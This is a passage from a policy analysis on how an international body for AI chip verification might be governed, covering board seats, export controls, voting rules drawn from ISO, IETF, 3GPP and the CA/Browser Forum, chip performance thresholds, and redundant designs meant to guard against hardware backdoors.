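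RISC-V International's board has both bought and elected seats. A member that pays at least $250,000 a year appoints its own director. Organisations on the cheaper paid tiers jointly elect three directors, while universities, non-profits and individuals, who pay nothing, elect two. Seventeen of the 22 current directors hold bought seats, so the elected directors can raise objections but cannot outvote them.

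The founders could give each class of member a fixed number of seats, however much its members pay. In the engineers' chamber, the classes might be chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies, AI developers and independent researchers. More cloud companies could then join without gaining their class any seats. Selling seats would be a poor alternative because the richest members, who could buy the most, would be the companies that the verification features are supposed to check.

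But the membership classes overlap. Google designs AI chips, rents them out, trains models on them and owns part of Anthropic, so it could seek influence in several classes at once. RISC-V International allows each member only one director. A body governing chip verification would need a similar limit that also covered subsidiaries and large shareholdings.

### Observers, small states and civil society

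An observer can usually see papers and speak, but cannot vote. The Trusted Computing Group has given observer status to the US government and to universities, including Oxford and Wuhan (Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Industry Liaison Program*). This status is a useful way to bring in outside expertise, and a country that has not decided whether to join a chip body could start as an observer.

Countries that depend on imported AI chips should have full votes in the governments' chamber. Observer status would be inadequate, because if the members decided to let chips block some work, the restriction would apply in these countries' data centres. Small states could share seats by region and rotate them, as the elected members of the IAEA's Board do, with a common technical staff to read the specifications for them.

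Civil society groups have less bargaining power because they don't make chips or buy many. RISC-V International's free membership tier and reserved seats are a reasonable model for including them. The body would also have to pay for their time, since a group with no staff to spare would get little use from a seat.

### Starting with allies or with China

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships for work on AI safety standards. It rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise:

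| Members | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten allied countries and the European Union | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, possibly with those allies | Medium | Medium | High |
| The countries in ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low |

The ratings are judgements, but they show the trade-offs a founder would face. A small group of allies, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, could build and test a prototype quickly. Its members already share some sensitive technology. But the group leaves out Taiwan, so the founders would need another way to involve the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips. China would also eventually face a finished design it had no part in writing. It responded to the Trusted Platform Module by developing its own version, and it would have more reason to do so here.

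Lu Dai, a Qualcomm executive, chairs Accellera, which writes standards for chip-design software. He has argued on commercial grounds for keeping Chinese companies as members. Chinese makers of this software have been joining Accellera, and Dai told the journalist Nick Flaherty that they want recognition that will help them sell abroad. He argued that if other countries expelled them, they would lose that prospect and return to their earlier approach, and China could still limit imports.

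Qualcomm has a large business in China, so Dai has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still plausible for design software, where a common standard helps a company find customers. It is weaker for verification features, because a Chinese chip that reports on its owner will not sell better abroad unless foreign governments or customers demand such reports.

RISC-V International, whose predecessor was an American foundation, became a Swiss association in March 2020 to reassure foreign members. Some had worried that US trade restrictions might cut them off. The chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were incorporated outside the United States (South China Morning Post's *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*). According to RISC-V International, there had been no US export restrictions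 on its work, and it moved to reduce uncertainty rather than to get round existing rules.

The organisation grew from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, according to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Free membership and royalty-free technology probably explain much of that growth. But the move did help keep rivals in the organisation. Nvidia now sits on the board with Huawei and Phytium, two Chinese companies under US export restrictions.

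A chip body could also base itself in a neutral country, but this would not free its American members from US law. RISC-V has the advantage of publishing its specifications for anyone to use, while a chip body might have to keep some details of a secure enclosure secret and could not simply share them with every member.

### Export controls on what members can share

Under US export rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export and may require a licence, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Letting that person inspect a device can also count as an export if the inspection reveals the technology. The Entity List adds restrictions on foreign organisations that the US government considers a security or foreign-policy risk, including Huawei since May 2019.

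The Commerce Department's 2020 export-control exception for standards meetings covered only Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List. *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security published in July 2024, explains that American companies still stayed silent because other listed organisations were taking part. Standards bodies also came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The department widened the exception in 2022. In 2024 it removed qualifying technology from the export rules altogether, so engineers can discuss that technology whoever takes part.

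The terms that the Bureau of Industry and Security had in force in August 2026 set two conditions:

- The work must be for a published standard, or for one that the group intends to publish.
- The technology must be subject to only the lightest controls, or belong to specified categories of cryptographic or spacecraft technology.

Technology for designing and making advanced AI chips is not among those categories. But the 2024 rule removed wording that had limited the exception to voluntary standards, so a standard that governments plan to make compulsory could qualify.

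A working group that included Huawei could probably discuss how a chip signs an attestation and how a verifier checks the signature. It could not rely on the exception to discuss how Nvidia should build a guarantee processor into its next AI chip, or to discuss a specification that members meant to keep confidential. It would need a legal ruling before discussing the physical defences of the enclosure.

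An industry group called TTRA wants a broader exception. It told the department that sharing information to write a public standard is hardly different from presenting it at an open conference, which the rules already allow (Export Compliance Daily (2024)). The comparison is imperfect, because engineers may discuss details in a working group that never reach the published text. But one commenter warned the department that excluding listed companies could harm security, because they might withhold the flaws they discover. A government could use such a flaw to cheat a verification system.

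The rules also affect countries that the United States does not treat as rivals. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced AI chips and related technology to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though some American-owned recipients are exempt (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An American engineer might therefore need a licence to explain a chip's design to a Singaporean official. A separate rule would extend export limits to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but the Commerce Department has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). If it takes effect, a chip body would have to check who owns each member before any discussion that the exception does not cover.

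These limits suggest a compromise between starting with allies and starting with China. A small group could build the prototype, while Chinese engineers help write the published reporting protocol from the first meeting. Both sides would then have a stake in the protocol their chips use, even if neither would show the other its chip designs. American officials should confirm the scope of the exception in writing before that meeting, because company lawyers may otherwise stop engineers from attending.

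### What competitors may agree

Competition law also limits what members can discuss. RISC-V International, for example, forbids competing members to discuss product costs, prices, distribution channels, or how to divide markets or allocate customers. A group working on verification features would soon want to know what an enclosure costs and which customers should receive unrestricted chips. Governments could decide which customers qualify in their own chamber, and an independent secretariat could collect cost figures in confidence and publish only totals.

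A 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases if they are open to interested parties, balance those parties' interests and allow appeals. Courts must weigh the benefits of such a body's work against the harm to competition, and a body that notifies the authorities in time also avoids triple damages. The law does not give the same protection to the companies that take part.

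The European Commission's guidelines normally treat a standard as harmless to competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. A closed group of founders would fail the first condition, and companies that promised one another to put the feature in every chip would fail the condition of voluntary compliance. An agreement that doesn't meet these conditions is not automatically illegal, but its members would have to justify it. Governments can remove much of this risk by making the feature compulsory, so that companies are obeying a law rather than a private agreement.

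### What members accept on joining

A company could help write a standard, wait until everyone depended on it, and then demand payment for a patent nobody could avoid using. Standards bodies prevent this by requiring a patent commitment from each member. At the Trusted Computing Group, members in every tier must license the necessary patents to one another on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, though they can still charge for them. RISC-V International requires members to license for free any patent needed to use what they have contributed to the specification, but they do not have to contribute anything.

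A free licence would be better for a compulsory verification feature, because buyers could not choose a cheaper alternative. But it might drive away a small company whose main asset is a patent on tamper-responsive enclosures. The body could buy a licence from such a company once, for everyone. Licensing commitments do not bind a patent holder that never joins, so someone would have to search for outside patents before the members settled on a design.

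RISC-V International treats contributions as public unless its board decides otherwise. This suits an instruction set and helps members stay within the export exception. But a body governing chip verification would need a private channel for reporting security flaws, and its lawyers would have to work out who could lawfully use that channel.

Members should also have to disclose their interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2024 that standards groups generally know which country a proposal comes from, but not which companies its participants work for. A chip body could require every delegate to list their employer, funders, relevant patents and government contracts in a register. The register would never be complete, because some government work is secret, but it would still show when supposedly independent experts worked for the same company.

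Dues are often the smaller part of the cost of membership. RISC-V International's members pay for their own staff and travel, and an experienced engineer's annual salary would be many times the Trusted Computing Group's highest listed fee. RISC-V International's board can also rewrite the regulations, including the patent policy, if 80 per cent of directors agree, and the changes bind anyone who remains a member after they take effect. A company that objects can resign in writing, but a government that had already put the standard into law would find it much harder to leave and would probably insist on approving such changes itself.

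### Whose staff do the work

The cost of staff time helps explain why formal rights do not produce equal influence. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, deliberately choosing people with different interests, including people who write standards, members of competing consortia, and users in companies and government. Their case study was standards for fairness and bias in large language models.

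The experts generally respected the established standards bodies and their procedures, but they said that few companies adopt the standards, technical committees struggle with questions of value, participation is unequal, and the work is too slow for AI. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is long enough for ISO to finish its quickest standards.

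ISO's AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked in. But richer countries sent larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained. Small companies and civil society groups lacked time and money. One interviewee said that some well-paid experts spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Broader participation also slowed the work, because people who attended only occasionally reopened questions that were nearly settled.

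The study relies on what insiders have noticed, so it cannot show how common each problem is, and Roberts and Ziosi say that their case is not representative. The difficulty over values should matter less for chips, because engineers can count operations correctly more easily than they can settle what is fair. The cost of attending meetings would be about the same. Roberts and Ziosi's explanation for OpenAI's absence also applies here. AI models work without common standards, so the company had little reason to take part, and AI chips likewise work without verification features. Developers may stay away until a law or a large customer makes the standard matter to them.

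One class of members can take over a standards body by recruiting enough voters. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that the company leading the effort was not immune from competition law. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described a less visible method, in which a large technology company places experts on several countries' committees, which lets it influence several national votes.

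Countries can gain influence by drafting standards, which a count of votes would miss. China led work on 220 ISO and IEC standards in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Hindi-language report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2026). Leading this work does not necessarily give China control, because other countries can still reject or amend a draft. Records of who wrote the important clauses and whom they worked for would be a better measure of influence, but Roberts and Ziosi found that many standards bodies publish very little of this information.

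A governing body can also come to depend on its members' fees. At RISC-V International's published minimum rate, the 17 members with bought board seats would together pay at least $4.25 million a year. A body that relied on a few chip makers to pay its staff might hesitate to offend them, even if their votes were limited. A chip body should therefore publish every year the share of attendance, drafting and income that comes from each membership class. If chip designers supplied most of all three, the other members could pay for more independent experts or cap any one company's contribution before a disputed vote arose.

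### What government AI institutes can contribute

Some of those experts could come from the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models and advise on policy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that these institutes combine technical staff with a public mandate and existing links to one another. They can also bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. Unlike ISO, they do not depend on selling copies of standards, so they could publish their work openly.

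Inside ISO, an institute would have to work through its country's standards organisation, by advising it or by having an expert nominated to a working group. A new chip body could give the institutes their own technical seats. The institutes could also negotiate with a Chinese counterpart in a smaller group. The 2024 paper suggested two existing Chinese research organisations for that role, and in 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association.

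The institutes know more about testing models than about protecting chips, so they would have to hire hardware engineers or borrow them from national laboratories. They are independent of industry, but not necessarily of their governments. A well-funded institute could lend engineers to a small state that had none, but that state might reasonably prefer to choose its own adviser and have the common budget pay the salary.

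## Decision rules for writing and revising the standard

The engineers will sometimes disagree, so the body needs a rule for how much opposition it can override. Suppose it has 20 members: six governments, six hardware makers and eight AI developers. They are considering a log inside the guarantee processor that records every time the chip powers up or down. Aarne and Petrie suggest this kind of log because it makes it harder to secretly power down a chip and tamper with it. The owner would have to explain any gap to an inspector. Five governments, two hardware makers and seven developers support the log, so the vote is 14 to 6.

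| Rule | With 14 in favour | With one more hardware maker | Hardware makers needed if everyone else agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds in favour | Passes (70%) | Passes (75%) | None |
| At least 71% in favour | Fails | Passes | One |
| At least 75% in favour | Fails | Passes | One |
| No more than a quarter against | Fails (30% against) | Passes (25% against) | One |
| A majority in each class | Fails (2 of 6 hardware makers) | Fails (3 of 6) | Four |

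The voting rule determines whether the other members can overrule the hardware makers. Under a two-thirds rule, governments and developers could together require the log without support from any company that would have to build it. With a threshold of 71 or 75 per cent, they would need the support of one hardware maker, perhaps one that already sells something similar. Only the class rule protects hardware makers as a group, and it protects governments in the same way, so three governments could block any proposal.

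Standards bodies usually leave abstentions out of the count. If the one opposing government abstained, support would rise to 14 of 19 votes, or 73.7 per cent, which is enough under the 71 per cent rule but not under a 75 per cent rule. A government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can therefore let it through by abstaining.

Members' votes could also be weighted. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on each country's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of them, so it can block the most important decisions, which need 85 per cent. If each hardware maker in the example had two votes because it bears the cost of the feature, the log would get 16 of 26 votes and fail even under a two-thirds rule. Weighting votes by chip sales could give Nvidia a veto.

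### How five standards bodies decide

ISO and the IEC now share a single rulebook. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) gave its effective date as 5 October 2026. The IEEE, an engineers' association, writes the Wi-Fi standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. The 3GPP partnership writes the standards for mobile networks. The CA/Browser Forum sets rules for the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

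| Body | What a proposal needs | What happens to objections |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | A "no" without technical comments does not count |
| IEEE | Ballots from 75% of the voting group, then 75% in favour | The drafting group must respond to comments |
| IETF | A chair's finding of rough consensus | The group must answer them, but need not accept them |
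| 3GPP | Consensus, or else 71% of votes cast | Opponents can force a vote on a provisional decision |
| CA/Browser Forum | Two-thirds of certificate issuers and a majority of browser makers | Either class can block |

All five seek agreement before counting votes. ISO/IEC (2026) and 3GPP define consensus in the same words, as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. By that definition there is no consensus on the log, because four of the six hardware makers are clearly an important part. But under ISO/IEC's rules, sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, and if they fail, they can record it and carry on. When a chair cannot tell whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can send it to the next stage.

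ISO's second test, the cap on votes against, counts the votes of countries outside the committee. In September 2007 Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, failed both tests, with support from 53 per cent of participating countries and 26 per cent of all votes against. Both sides had recruited voters, as the conduit makers did in 1980, and around ten countries had become participating members shortly before the vote. Some of them then did not vote in the committee's other ballots, which failed because too few members had voted.

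The IETF tries to prevent either side of a dispute from winning by recruiting more supporters. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a chair should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. If a hundred engineers back a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody addresses the warning. If the active experts have already answered an objection, the chair can proceed even if the objector brings in a hundred colleagues who repeat it. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, but only to find out where the discussion should start.

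The chair would want to know why the hardware makers objected to the power log. They might say the log would reveal how busy a customer's data centre is. The group could then encrypt the log so that only an inspector could read it. After that change, the chair could find rough consensus even if the hardware makers still voted no.

This method probably produces better designs than a simple count, but it depends on people trusting the chair. In April 2025 the chairs of an IETF group on web encryption declared rough consensus to adopt a draft that relies on a new quantum-resistant algorithm without an older one as a safeguard. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein denied that there was consensus and appealed to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). In its response, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no failure of process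 by the directors who had handled the complaint, but declined to rule directly on the decision to adopt the draft. Bernstein appealed again, and the IESG (2025) replied 16 days later, but the dispute continued into 2026.

The IETF could tolerate that dispute because its standards are voluntary. In a chip body, an American chair might tell Chinese engineers that the group had answered their objection to a security feature, or a Chinese chair might tell Americans the same. Neither government would be likely to accept that judgement about a feature its data centres had to install. The body could still use the IETF's method to improve a draft, then vote on whether to adopt it.

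In 3GPP, a chair can declare a "working agreement" when a small minority keeps objecting. Work then continues on the majority's option, and opponents have until a week before the relevant meeting to demand a vote. If fewer than 71 per cent support the agreement in that vote, the group must reverse every change that rested on it. This prevents an objector from stopping work simply by refusing to agree, but the group may have to discard months of work. A working agreement on the log would be risky, because its 70 per cent support falls just short of the threshold.

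A 3GPP member normally gains a vote at its second face-to-face meeting and loses it after missing three in a row. In *Procedures for the New Age*, Hayes describes attendance as proof of commitment. When the pandemic moved meetings online, 3GPP had to rewrite these rules, and in March 2022 it paused formal votes for two meetings of each group so that companies that had lost out could qualify to vote. Attendance rules keep out people who appear only for a vote, but they favour companies with large travel budgets. Large companies can also join through several subsidiaries, so 3GPP has capped each corporate group at 16 votes in a ballot since 2024, with no more than eight through any one regional partner.

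The IEEE's 75 per cent rule has produced deadlock. In the early 2000s two camps, one including Intel and the other led by a Motorola business, wanted different designs for short-range wireless links. Each had enough votes to block the other. The group disbanded in January 2006 after about three years, and both camps developed their designs without an IEEE standard. Later that year the IEEE suspended another wireless group after complaints that a few companies dominated it, and that group eventually switched from one vote per engineer to one per organisation.

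### A veto for each class

The CA/Browser Forum is the closest precedent for separate majorities, because its two classes of members have different powers. Issuers sell certificates, while browser makers decide which certificates their software will trust. The Forum's *Bylaws* require two-thirds of the issuers' votes and at least half plus one of the browser makers' votes. Its *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022* lists only three browser makers' votes, from Apple, Google and Mozilla, so any two of them could have blocked the ballot.

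In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a website certificate from about two years to one. Shorter lives limit the damage from a stolen or mistaken certificate but make more work for issuers and their customers. All the browser makers voted yes, but only about a third of the issuers did, and the ballot failed. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the other large browser makers followed. In 2025 the forum voted to cut the limit in stages to 47 days. According to Sectigo, a certificate issuer, no browser maker voted against the change and almost all the issuers' votes were in favour.

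The issuers' veto delayed the change by only months, because the browser makers could impose it anyway. Governments would have similar power over chip makers, since they can require a feature by law. A veto for hardware makers would therefore be most useful on questions that a law cannot settle, such as whether a log will survive a power cut or interfere with cooling. Governments that overruled them on such a question might get a feature that did not work.

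Governments are harder to overrule, because a vote that settles an international standard may not change what a country requires in its own market. In 2006 ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI, a Chinese method of Wi-Fi encryption, in favour of the IEEE's. China appealed, accusing the other side of unfair conduct, and later required Wi-Fi phones sold in China to support WAPI.

### Agendas, appeals and deadlock

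The order of votes can decide the result. When a 3GPP group chooses between two options, the chair puts them to the vote one at a time and picks the order. Suppose five of the 20 members would accept only option A, five only option B, and ten either. Each option could get 15 votes, or 75 per cent, so whichever the chair puts to the vote first wins. A chip body could avoid this by asking members about both options on the same ballot. Resnick mentions IETF groups that tossed a coin to decide which proposal to discuss first, but the coin did not decide which one they adopted.

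Rules on notice and ballots also limit the chair's control. 3GPP requires a draft agenda, with likely votes marked, at least 21 days before a meeting. In the CA/Browser Forum, any voting member can bring a ballot if two others support it, so the chair cannot keep a proposal off the agenda.

The choice of committee can determine which countries' votes count towards approving a standard. When several ISO committees worked on a standard together, ISO used to count only the votes of countries participating in the lead committee. It now counts the votes of participating members of all the committees involved, with one vote per country. Verification features could fall under security, AI or semiconductors, so the old rule would have given governments a reason to fight over which committee took the lead.

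Deadlines can help the side that wants no standard. ISO and the IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final vote after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so an opponent only has to prolong the debate until then. But a committee can publish an unfinished standard as a "technical specification" if two-thirds of its participating members agree. A chip standards body could make this the default, publishing the parts members had already accepted when time ran out.

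An appeal should be able to correct a decision without stopping all other work. At ISO and the IEC, a country has eight weeks to appeal, and the committee can continue as far as the final vote in the meantime. Appeals over drafts must involve a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation. The CA/Browser Forum's procedure is more disruptive, because a vote becomes void if a member gives notice during the review period that it will not license a relevant patent. Members can vote again after a special group examines the problem.

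The members must also be able to appoint the people who hear appeals. The World Trade Organization chose its appeal judges by consensus, which allowed the United States to block new appointments from 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, so a government that lost at the first stage could avoid a binding result by appealing. In a body governing chip verification, judges could stay in office until the members elected their successors by a two-thirds vote.

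### Which chips the rules cover

The question members would have to revisit most often is which chips need the verification features. The best-known attempt to define such a group of chips is 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the US export control list. Its first version, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with very fast connections to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had slower connections but computed as fast as the restricted A100.

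The Commerce Department dropped the connection test a year later and adopted two measures:

- **Total processing performance** is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- **Performance density** is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800. The density measure catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, and a lower tier covers some chips that score between 1,600 and 4,800.

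This version covered less than Aarne and Petrie suggest. They cite it as evidence that workable thresholds are possible, and say it appears to have covered the relevant chips because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. But Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one test in the lower tier began, and the chip's density was just low enough that the other test did not apply. The H20 also had fast memory, which neither measure counted, so it was good at running models that other chips had trained. The US government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

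Chip designers can aim to stay below any published threshold. Members could therefore review every new data-centre chip that scored within, say, 20 per cent of the threshold. They could also add measures such as memory speed to the formula, but a longer formula would take more time to negotiate and still leave gaps.

Gaming chips make the line harder to draw. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, scores about 5,285, more than the A100, a data-centre chip that scores about 4,992. The US rules exempt chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, but only if they score below 4,800, so Nvidia made a slightly slower 4090 for China.

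Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice a company or state that used these chips in bulk, and doubt that enough exist to build a large secret cluster. Small groups could still use them to adapt or run models. If that became dangerous, they suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking, to encourage makers to sell consumer chips that are harder to misuse. A limit on networking would be better than a test based on marketing, because a company can easily change its advertising.

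Voting to revise the standard cannot add a feature to chips that customers already own. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. About 95,000 A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, could do the same work in the same time. The standard would therefore need a limit on the size of clusters built from older chips as well as a threshold for new ones. Aarne and Petrie also propose recalling some older chips to add the feature. They would set a lower threshold for registration, which costs little, so that members could extend oversight later if the less powerful chips proved more dangerous than expected.

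### Reviewing the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more chips every year, because new chips are faster. In 1999, Apple's new desktop computer exceeded a US export limit meant for supercomputers. The United States raised the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries including China and Russia from 7 billion operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. For part of that period, Congress required the government to wait six months before each increase took effect, and it later cut the wait to 60 days.

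A threshold that rose automatically with the best chips would solve that problem, but chips that fell below it could still become more dangerous, because better algorithms let developers get the same results from fewer or older chips. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On that view, it is enough to govern the most powerful systems at any given time. That may hold for threats that a stronger model can counter in time, but it is less reassuring if an older model can already help someone cause serious harm.

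Because no formula settles this, the members should review the threshold on a fixed schedule, and once a year would fit Nvidia's release cycle. They should also decide in advance what happens if they cannot agree. If the old threshold stayed in force, coverage would grow without a vote, and hardware makers would need the support of two-thirds of the members to relax the threshold. If it expired, any seven of the 20 members could end coverage by refusing to renew it. As a compromise, the old threshold could stay for one more year, and then a technical panel's recommendation would apply unless two-thirds of governments rejected it.

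Engineers can say how to measure a chip's performance and which products a given threshold would cover, but weighing the remaining risk against the cost is a political judgement that belongs in the governments' chamber. ISO's rule that a "no" vote counts only if it comes with technical comments would not suit that chamber, because a government worried about spying would have to invent an engineering objection.

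The separation would also keep political bargains out of the design. Governments routinely trade concessions, and one might reasonably accept a lower threshold in return for fewer inspections. Resnick warns that in engineering, when two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, the group is left with two unsolved problems. Some technical compromises do work. In 2016, 3GPP companies split 5G between two rival error-correcting codes, using one for data and the other, which Huawei championed, for control signals, and each suited its task reasonably well. But if some members of a chip body accepted a weak enclosure in return for others accepting a weak log, an attacker could exploit both.

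Even a fair vote on the threshold might not bind a country that makes its own advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that nothing in the hardware would stop such a country from producing chips without the feature after a disagreement, so members would have to keep renegotiating. The governments' chamber could require the support of the main chip-producing states as well as two-thirds of all governments. This would give those states a veto, but members would know before publishing a threshold whether it had any chance of working.

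### Are standards bodies too slow for AI?

A common objection to setting a standard is that AI changes faster than any committee can write. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) gives this some support, noting that a standard tied to one AI system's architecture may soon be out of date and that a US workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years. ISO and the IEC are faster, but their default periods for the proposal, the committee draft and the two main ballots still add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing. Nvidia could release a new generation of chips in that time.

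ISO and the IEC also have faster procedures, such as the "publicly available specification", which they can publish after an eight-week ballot with a simple majority. Under that rule, six governments and five developers in the 20-member body could pass a specification even if every hardware maker opposed it. The specification would lapse after six years unless it was converted into another type of document. This would suit an interim standard, but because competing specifications on the same subject are allowed, two blocs could each publish their own and never merge them.

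An outside organisation can also submit a finished document for adoption. Under the 2026 rules, it needs an eight-week vote to be recognised, a four-week vote to start and a 12-week vote on the text. This is fast because the text stays as submitted. If comments show that it needs immediate changes, the adoption ends or the document goes through the ordinary process. The Trusted Computing Group took a similar route when it submitted its Trusted Platform Module specification to ISO and the IEC. The speed would appeal to a chip body too, but a rival government would again face a design that others had finished without it.

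Office Open XML shows how a fast track can go wrong. Its sponsors submitted about 6,000 pages to an earlier fast-track procedure in December 2006. After the failed vote, delegates had five days in February 2008 to consider roughly a thousand proposed responses to comments, and they settled most of them in a single batch without discussion. The format then passed, with 75 per cent of participating countries in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. ISO published the standard in November 2008, almost two years after it was submitted, and many members were angry about how the fast track had been used.

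The CA/Browser Forum has a better record because it usually amends a few clauses of an existing text. It allows at least seven days for discussion and exactly seven for voting, followed by a patent review of 30 or 60 days, so a small change can take effect in about seven weeks. Narayanan and colleagues drew a similar lesson from cybersecurity, where standards need incremental updates as threats change. ISO and the IEC also let a committee appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes. A chip body could put its performance threshold and list of approved algorithms in an annex that it can revise quickly, and require a larger majority and more time to change the core design.

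Faster voting would do less to speed up hardware changes. A new chip typically takes two years or more to design and bring to market, so a physical feature approved today would miss the next generation or two. Members could revise firmware and reporting rules much sooner, although the chips would accept new firmware only with the required signatures.

Some revisions could not wait even seven weeks. For example, a researcher might find that a brief power cut erases the log. Under ISO and IEC rules, a quick correction can fix only a mistake in the text, so responding to a newly discovered attack would normally require an amendment and another round of ballots. A chip body could instead let a simple majority of its engineers approve an emergency revision within days. The revision should expire after six months unless the members confirm it by the usual majority. It should only repair an existing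 feature, so that a government could not use an emergency to collect new data or extend the rules to more chips.

Publishing the revision would also tell attackers where the flaw was. If the body informed only a few members first, those members could exploit the flaw while the rest were still exposed. It would be safer for the body to tell every government at the same time, publish the repair as soon as chips could install it, and treat logs from the days in between as unreliable.

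## Agreeing on a design that rivals can trust

Even if a majority adopts a design, a government that suspects a hidden flaw in it will refuse to install the chips. Petrie and Aarne want to rule out both backdoors, which would let an outsider secretly watch or control a chip, and deliberate weaknesses, which would let a chip's owner cheat while the chip's reports still looked accurate. A Chinese company buying an American chip would worry mostly about backdoors, while an American official reading reports from a Chinese chip would worry mostly about deliberate weaknesses.

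Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to reach a design that both sides could accept. Members could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or combine overlapping parts from rival blocs.

| Route | Cost | Distrust it removes | Distrust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review an existing design | The least time and money, unless reviewers demand major changes | Suspicion of careless mistakes and of anything a reader can find in the design | The original designers may have planted a flaw too subtle to find |
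| Develop a new design together | Years of joint engineering, with some secrets shared | Suspicion that one side had a hidden reason for a design choice | Participants learn the design well enough to attack it |
| Combine parts from rival blocs | Roughly twice the security hardware | The need to trust the other bloc's parts | Both blocs' parts may share a flaw in their common specification |

Rivals could review commercial security chips, but the makers usually design these to resist thieves and hackers rather than hostile states, and they rush new products to market. Buyers cannot easily judge a chip's security, so they have little reason to pay more for a secure one. Aarne and Petrie prefer designs from non-profit, open-source projects such as seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved mathematically that its code follows its specification. They expect that a very suspicious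 state might still accept only a new design.

In a joint project, engineers would have to justify each choice to colleagues from rival countries. If the American engineers wanted an unusual sensor layout and could not explain why it was better than the usual one, the Chinese engineers could insist on the usual one. This would make a backdoor hard to hide, but the process would be slow. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that hardware built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. The members would have to agree on the design before that work could start.

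The device would have two guarantee processors, one from the American bloc and one from the Chinese bloc, that follow the same specification. Suppose the American processor had a secret command that made it report 10²⁵ operations for a training run that used 10²⁶. The Chinese processor would report the true number, and the device would lock because the two reports did not match. India could also trust the device, even if it trusted neither bloc, as long as the blocs did not collude.

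Aarne and Petrie suggest that this redundancy might raise the overhead from about 5 per cent of the AI chip's cost to 10 per cent. If one set of security parts adds 5 per cent, a second set at a similar price adds another 5. On a $30,000 chip, the overhead would rise from $1,500 to $3,000. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements. They also guess that buyers would tolerate an overhead of only about 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, so a redundant design would probably need strong political backing.

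If the device locks when its redundant processors disagree, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Under a verification-based agreement, the device could instead keep working and record the disagreement for inspectors.

### Why enclosures are harder to check than logic

A processor's logic and firmware both begin as code, so reviewers in Beijing and Washington can work on identical copies, run the same tests and, for some properties, prove that the code always follows the specification. They can also compile the firmware themselves and compare the result with the measurement that the chip signs. Inspectors must separately check that the factory built the approved design, because none of these steps proves that it did.

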